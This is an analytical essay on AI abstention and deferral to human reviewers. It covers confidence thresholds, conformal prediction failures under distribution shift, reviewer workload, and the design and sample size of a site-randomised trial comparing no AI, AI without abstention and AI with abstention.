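*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested small language models that pick an answer from a fixed list, as software does when it routes a customer's message to the right department. After training on four tasks, the smallest model got 78.5% of answers right on those tasks. It got only 19.2% right when sorting bank customers' queries into 77 categories, and 38.2% when sorting financial tweets into 20. Even among the 5% of answers it was most confident about, 30–60% were wrong on these two new tasks, so no practical confidence threshold could have made it reliable. A larger model got 56.3% and 59.5% right on the same two tasks. When the researchers removed the correct option from the list, so that any answer would be wrong, their full system still answered about 60% of the time.

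A higher confidence threshold can also lower accuracy, as Jones and colleagues found for some groups. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) proves exactly when this happens. Selective accuracy, the system's accuracy on cases at or above the threshold, never falls as the threshold rises if and only if accuracy in every confidence band is no higher than accuracy on all the cases above that band. Doku calls a band that breaks this rule an "inversion zone". Suppose a system is right on 90 of 100 cases with confidence between 0.8 and 0.9, but on only 80 of 100 with higher confidence. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 then lowers selective accuracy from 85% to 80%.

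Doku looked for such zones in film ratings, using the number of past ratings for a user or film as the measure of confidence. For new users, declining to make the least certain 25% of predictions reduced the typical error from 1.057 to 1.012 stars. But when the model learned from early ratings and predicted later ones, the error fell from 1.027 to 1.021 as abstention rose to 10%, then climbed to 1.035 at 25%.

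According to Doku, a count of past ratings shows where data is missing, but not where conditions have changed. Someone with hundreds of old ratings may have developed different tastes, yet the system is most confident about such users. The effect is small and comes mainly from one dataset, and Doku ran no live experiment. But a hospital that measures confidence by the number of similar past patients could easily have the same problem after it changes its equipment.

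Engineers often respond to drift by recalibrating the threshold on recent data. In Doku's test, this gave an average error of 1.032 at 15% abstention, slightly worse than the 1.028 from leaving the threshold alone. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* explains why recalibration often does little. If recalibration preserves the order of the confidence scores, the system answers the same cases at any given coverage. Improving the ranking requires new information. When Doku trained five models and declined the predictions on which they disagreed most, the error fell from 1.024 to 1.001 at 25% abstention, with one small rise along the way.

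### Floods from strict thresholds and long queues

A very cautious threshold can make a system decline nearly every case. When Saeed's team set a target error rate of 5%, their full system declined every unfamiliar case with the smallest model and 98.6% with the larger one. It met the target mainly because it decided so few cases. The main cause was that the system had too few test cases to prove that any threshold met the target. Unfamiliarity mattered less, since the system also declined every familiar case in five of six runs. Even if it makes no errors, a system must answer 45 test cases to show with 90% confidence that its error rate is below 5%, and 230 to show that it is below 1%.

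With a looser error target of 10%, the system using the smallest model answered 33% of unfamiliar cases and exceeded the target in 4 of 27 tests. With the larger model, it answered 60% and exceeded the target in 6 of 27. A reviewer could therefore receive most of the cases while the system still made too many errors on the ones it answered.

An operator can limit the number of declined cases, as the FALCON system in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* does. This keeps reviewers from being overloaded, but if more cases become hard, the system has to decide some that it would otherwise have declined, and the harm then comes from errors in those cases instead of from an overloaded review queue.

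In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) instead let the threshold depend on the queue, as Lykouris and Weng did for content moderation, but also include the price of each review. Suppose an error counts as a loss of 1, each waiting case adds 0.01 per minute, and a review takes two minutes on average. If no more cases arrive, adding one to a queue of four means a wait of ten minutes and a loss of 0.1. Ignoring the price of the review, the system should then defer only if it has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. With 19 cases already waiting, the threshold rises to 40%.

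The system also has to estimate its own accuracy, and it gets the correct answer only for cases it defers. If it overestimates its accuracy on some kind of case, it stops sending those cases for review and gets no answers that could correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues' method therefore starts with low estimates of accuracy and defers more cases at first. But their theory assumes that reviewers are always right and that the AI's accuracy at each level of confidence never changes. After a shift, the AI could become unreliable on a kind of case it used to handle safely, when the system no longer sends any of those cases to people.

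Reviewers may also respond to a heavy load by checking less. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents, across 11,429 reviews. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, while their comments on specific lines fell by 22% and the time to complete a review grew 3.5-fold. The size of the code changes stayed about the same, so easier work probably doesn't explain the rise in approvals. The study is observational, and some reviewers may have learned which agents to trust. A test that counted only completed reviews would miss this kind of decline in checking.

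### What conformal methods guarantee

For almost any model, conformal prediction can produce lists of possible answers with a guarantee that, on average, they contain the correct answer at least a chosen share of the time, such as 90%. Statisticians call this share "coverage", but "hit rate" avoids confusion with the share of cases a system decides. To set up the method, an engineer takes a set of calibration cases with known answers and scores each one by subtracting the probability the model gave to the correct answer from 1. For a 90% guarantee, she finds the value that about 90% of the scores don't exceed. If that value is 0.7, the list for each new case includes every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.3. A common abstention policy is to answer only when the list has exactly one entry.

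The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the calibration cases and the new ones are equally likely to appear in any order. In practice, as *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) explains, the new cases should come from the same distribution as the calibration cases. A distribution shift breaks this assumption.

Even without a shift, the guarantee does not ensure that single answers are reliable. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) describes two ways for a yes-or-no test to reach a 90% hit rate. It could give a single answer in 90% of cases, be right in eight out of nine of them, and list both answers in the rest. Or it could list both answers in 90% of cases, which is always correct but useless, and give a wrong single answer in the other 10%. In the second case, a policy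 that answered only when the list had one entry would be wrong every time it answered.

The guarantee also covers only the average over all patients. In a hypothetical example from Mehrtens and colleagues, the hit rate is 92% for white patients, who make up 95% of the total, and 62% for Black patients, but the average still exceeds 90%. In their test on skin images, the overall hit rate met the target but the rate for melanoma fell below it.

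Related methods directly control errors on the kept cases, which is closer to what an abstention policy needs. One is the certified threshold that Saeed's team used. Another, conformal risk control, limits the average of a chosen loss. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) notes that this method also needs exchangeability. It adds that when predictions are ranges, a valid guarantee is of little use if the range becomes too wide to inform a decision.

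*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) shows that the guarantee can fail badly. Five models learned to detect chronic kidney disease from the records of a hospital in India. Against a target of 90%, their hit rates were between 80% and 98% on other patients from that hospital, but between 21% and 25% on 97 patients in Boston. Four of the five models still gave a single answer for at least 80% of the Boston patients. One gave a single answer for all of them and was right on 23.7%, the same share as had the disease, which is the result it would get by diagnosing everyone with it.

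This test was deliberately harsh. Seven of the 24 measurements weren't available in Boston, so Eniolade filled them in with typical Indian values, and the disease was much less common in Boston. A careful hospital would probably notice these differences before using the models. But the models' output showed little sign of trouble, and an abstention policy based on their lists would have sent few patients to a doctor.

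### Repairs and what they need

The most reliable fix is to recalibrate on cases from the new setting. Mehrtens and colleagues trained models on tissue images from three clinics, and the guarantee failed at two others. Recalibrating on 1,000 labelled images from the new clinics restored it. But someone has to label those images and repeat the work for each new setting. Guarantees for separate groups also need a calibration set for each group, which is hard to collect when a disease or a group is rare.

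Other repairs use unlabelled cases. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* compares the old and new cases to estimate how far the hit rate may fall, then adjusts the method to reduce the drop. Saeed and colleagues used an alarm that compared how often their model predicted each category with the usual frequencies. It detected 95–99% of the changes in the mix of categories that other alarms missed.

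An alarm can detect a shift in conditions without measuring how much harm the shift is doing. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined eight supply-chain prediction tasks during the COVID-19 pandemic. Standard alarms detected a shift in all eight, but the loss in hit rate ranged from under 1% to over 70%, and the strength of the alarm barely predicted it. Heavy reliance on a single input predicted the loss much better, with a correlation of 0.85 across 16 tasks. An operator who switched to human review after every alarm would sometimes flood reviewers with cases unnecessarily.

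According to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), any guarantee that covers every possible shift requires either assumptions about the shift or the freedom to abstain. In some versions of the theory, the system can reject an entire new setting, as Waymo did when it suspended its Bay Area service before a storm. A hospital or an emergency service usually can't do that, because somebody still has to treat the patients.

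Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves a related result for banks that approve or block payments automatically. Two situations can look identical in all the data a bank has so far, yet every current automated decision may be right in one and wrong in the other. The bank can't tell which situation it is in from a better confidence score alone. It has to assume something about how quickly fraud changes, and it needs recent checks to make that assumption credible.

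### Three arms, randomised by site

A study that could settle the argument would compare three arrangements:

- **No AI:** people decide every case as they did before.
- **AI without abstention:** the model gives an answer on every case.
- **AI with abstention:** the same model gives an answer only on the cases it keeps, and people decide the rest.

If the law or medical ethics requires a doctor to make every decision, she can do so in all three arms, as long as the two AI arms differ only in whether the system withholds answers. Comparing those two arms measures the effect of abstention. If researchers compared the abstaining system only with no AI, they could credit abstention with an improvement that came from the model.

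Researchers should randomise whole sites, or long periods at a site, instead of individual cases. If a clinic split its cases between two policies, both groups would probably wait for the same doctors. If the abstention policy then sent those doctors too many cases, the comparison cases would be delayed too, and the study would underestimate the harm. The Swedish MASAI trial randomised individual women, which suited its question about missed cancers but would be a poor way to measure backlogs.

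*AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* is the protocol for a trial across Brazil in which every city starts without AI and cities switch to it at different times. This stepped-wedge design lets researchers separate the effect of AI from changes over time. Researchers could adapt it to study abstention by randomly assigning each site to AI with or without abstention when the site switches, and keeping some sites without AI until the end so that all three arms go through the same stress periods.

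Sites shouldn't normally switch back to working without AI. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for studies of AI in heart imaging, warns that what clinicians learn from the AI may carry over into later periods. If researchers do alternate between policies, they should leave a gap between periods and attribute each case to the policy in force when it arrived. Otherwise, a policy that creates a backlog on Friday would look better than it is, because those cases would count against the policy in force on Monday.

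### The missing outcomes

Ordinary records leave out half of what researchers need to know about each kind of case.

| | AI's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Kept case | Known | Often unknown, because nobody checks it |
| Declined case | Often hidden | Sometimes known after a person investigates |

The gap in the bottom row makes it impossible to tell whether the system was right to decline. Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023), in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, treat abstentions as missing data. If a system always declines certain cases and hides its answers, its accuracy on those cases could be anything from perfect to terrible. An outside evaluator can estimate it only if the system answers a randomly chosen share of them. In a planned trial, it is simpler and safer for the software to record its answer on every declined case without showing it to the person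 who decides. Hospitals would need to require this in their contracts, because a vendor may regard the hidden answers as confidential.

The hidden answer shows what the AI would have said, but not what a doctor would have done after seeing it. Deferral can also change how people decide, as *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found with the 259 clinicians. The study therefore needs real people making decisions in every arm.

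Researchers have to check a random sample of the cases the system keeps. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) describes the selective-labels problem, in which outcomes are known only for the cases a decision-maker selected. For example, a bank may learn whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, and those it accepts are a poor guide to those it refuses. Complaints have a similar bias, since they come from people who noticed a mistake and had time to object.

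If auditors checked a random 450 of the 9,000 kept cases in the invented example and found 10 errors, they would estimate 200 errors in total. The 95% interval would run from about 110 to 360, so an audit this small could miss a large rise in errors. Auditors can check suspicious cases more often if they weight the results. If they check one in five cases near the threshold and one in 50 elsewhere, each error they find near the threshold counts as five and each error elsewhere counts as 50. They always need to check some of the most confident cases, because errors there would otherwise go unnoticed.

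Audits also take time from the people who handle declined cases. At five minutes each, 450 audits take 37.5 hours, on top of the 83 hours for declined cases. Deng simulated audits with financial data and found that too few delayed automation, while too many eventually increased the total workload. In one dataset, the system automated 84.4% of decisions, but people still reviewed 24.1% of cases, including audits.

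### A ledger and planned stress

Each arm needs separate records for every kind of receiver and every group of people affected. An average could hide that a policy saves each radiologist ten minutes but takes up an afternoon for each patient it sends to another clinic.

| Entry | What to record | What is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | All work on declined cases, including retakes, calls and audits | Work by people outside the organisation, such as dispatchers on hold |
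| Delay | Time from arrival to final decision, including the longest waits | Cases that nobody ever decides |
| Errors | Wrong final decisions on kept and declined cases | Patients whose retinal images the software refused |
| Complaints | Who complained, and whether the system had declined the case | People who never learned that AI was involved |
| Claims | Who sued whom, and over which decision | Claims that settle early |
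| Payments | Who finally paid, after insurance and contracts | Agreements by which one company reimburses another |

Researchers should also plan stress periods and randomise their timing where possible. Saeed and colleagues tested a gradual version of this. They used 200 familiar cases, followed by 200 more of which 25%, 50% or 100% came from a changed setting. A hospital could replay old scans from another scanner, add cases of a disease that is new to the software, or reduce the number of reviewers for a day. In each period, researchers would measure the error rate on confident answers, the peak queue length and how long the queue took to clear.

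Some stresses are too dangerous to impose on real patients or road users, such as delaying an ambulance to see how a robotaxi company copes. Researchers can study these with simulations and drills, and prepare to collect the full set of data when a real blackout or flood occurs. When they study a live system under stress, they should set a limit on the queue in advance and return to the old procedure if the queue exceeds it.

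*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) notes that deferral studies typically consider one model and one human, learn the deferral rule from past data and ignore limits such as staffing. A policy that performed best in such a study could still fail when there are more cases than the available staff can review.

### How many cases the study needs

Suppose the error rate is 2.0% without abstention and researchers want to detect a fall to 1.6%. They choose the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The number of cases per arm is

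n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.020 and p₂ = 0.016, this gives about 17,300 cases per arm, or 17,800 with a common correction for small counts. To detect the same fall within a group that makes up a tenth of all cases, each arm needs about 173,000 cases so that it includes 17,300 from that group. MASAI had about 53,000 women per arm, which would be enough for the overall comparison but far too few for a comparison within such a group.

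Cases from one site also tend to resemble each other because they share staff, equipment and patients. To account for this, researchers multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per site and ρ measures the similarity within a site. The table's adjusted figures are based on 500 cases per site.

| What the study should detect | Cases per arm |
|---|---|
| Fall from 2.0% to 1.6%, all cases | 17,300 |
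| The same, with slight similarity within sites (ρ = 0.001) | 26,000 |
| The same, with more similarity (ρ = 0.01) | 104,000 |
| Fall from 2.0% to 1.6% in a group of one in ten | 173,000 |
| Rise from 2% to 4% during a stress period | 1,140 |

The third row would require about 208 sites per arm, so researchers should estimate ρ from existing records before choosing a design. Correcting for three comparisons between the arms would raise the first figure to about 23,100. All the figures assume that researchers learn the correct answer for every case. If they audit only a sample, they will need many more cases.

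The last row is more encouraging because a silent failure that doubles the error rate is fairly easy to detect, even in a short stress period, if someone checks the answers. A hospital that can't afford the full trial could still run this part.

### What each side would need to see

The case for abstention would be strong if the abstention arm made fewer total errors than both other arms, and if this advantage held during the stress periods and outweighed the extra labour and delay. A lower error rate on the cases the system kept wouldn't be enough. The case would be stronger still if the hidden answers were wrong more often than people's decisions on the same cases.

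Critics who say abstention shifts work onto people would be right if total errors barely changed while reviewers, public services or users spent more time and faced longer delays. They would also have a good argument if errors fell on average but one group waited much longer and gained nothing. If the policy helped in normal weeks but failed during stress, its overall effect would depend on how often such stress occurs and how much harm results. For example, a policy that avoids 100 errors a week for 50 weeks and adds 1,000 a week in the other two still avoids a net 3,000 errors a year, but a failure that delays ambulances could do more harm than many small errors.

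No trial of this size could settle who bears the liability. An arm with 17,300 cases and an error rate of 1.6% has about 277 errors. If one error in 100 leads to a claim, that makes about three claims, which may arrive years after the trial ends. Researchers would need records from insurers, hospitals and companies across many sites, showing whether the system kept or declined each case, who was sued and who finally paid. They would also need the total numbers of kept and declined cases to calculate the rate of claims for each.

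Even complete claims data would leave out harm that nobody sued over. Companies would therefore also have to disclose incidents, including near misses and the duration and location of each failure, which Waymo kept confidential after the blackout.
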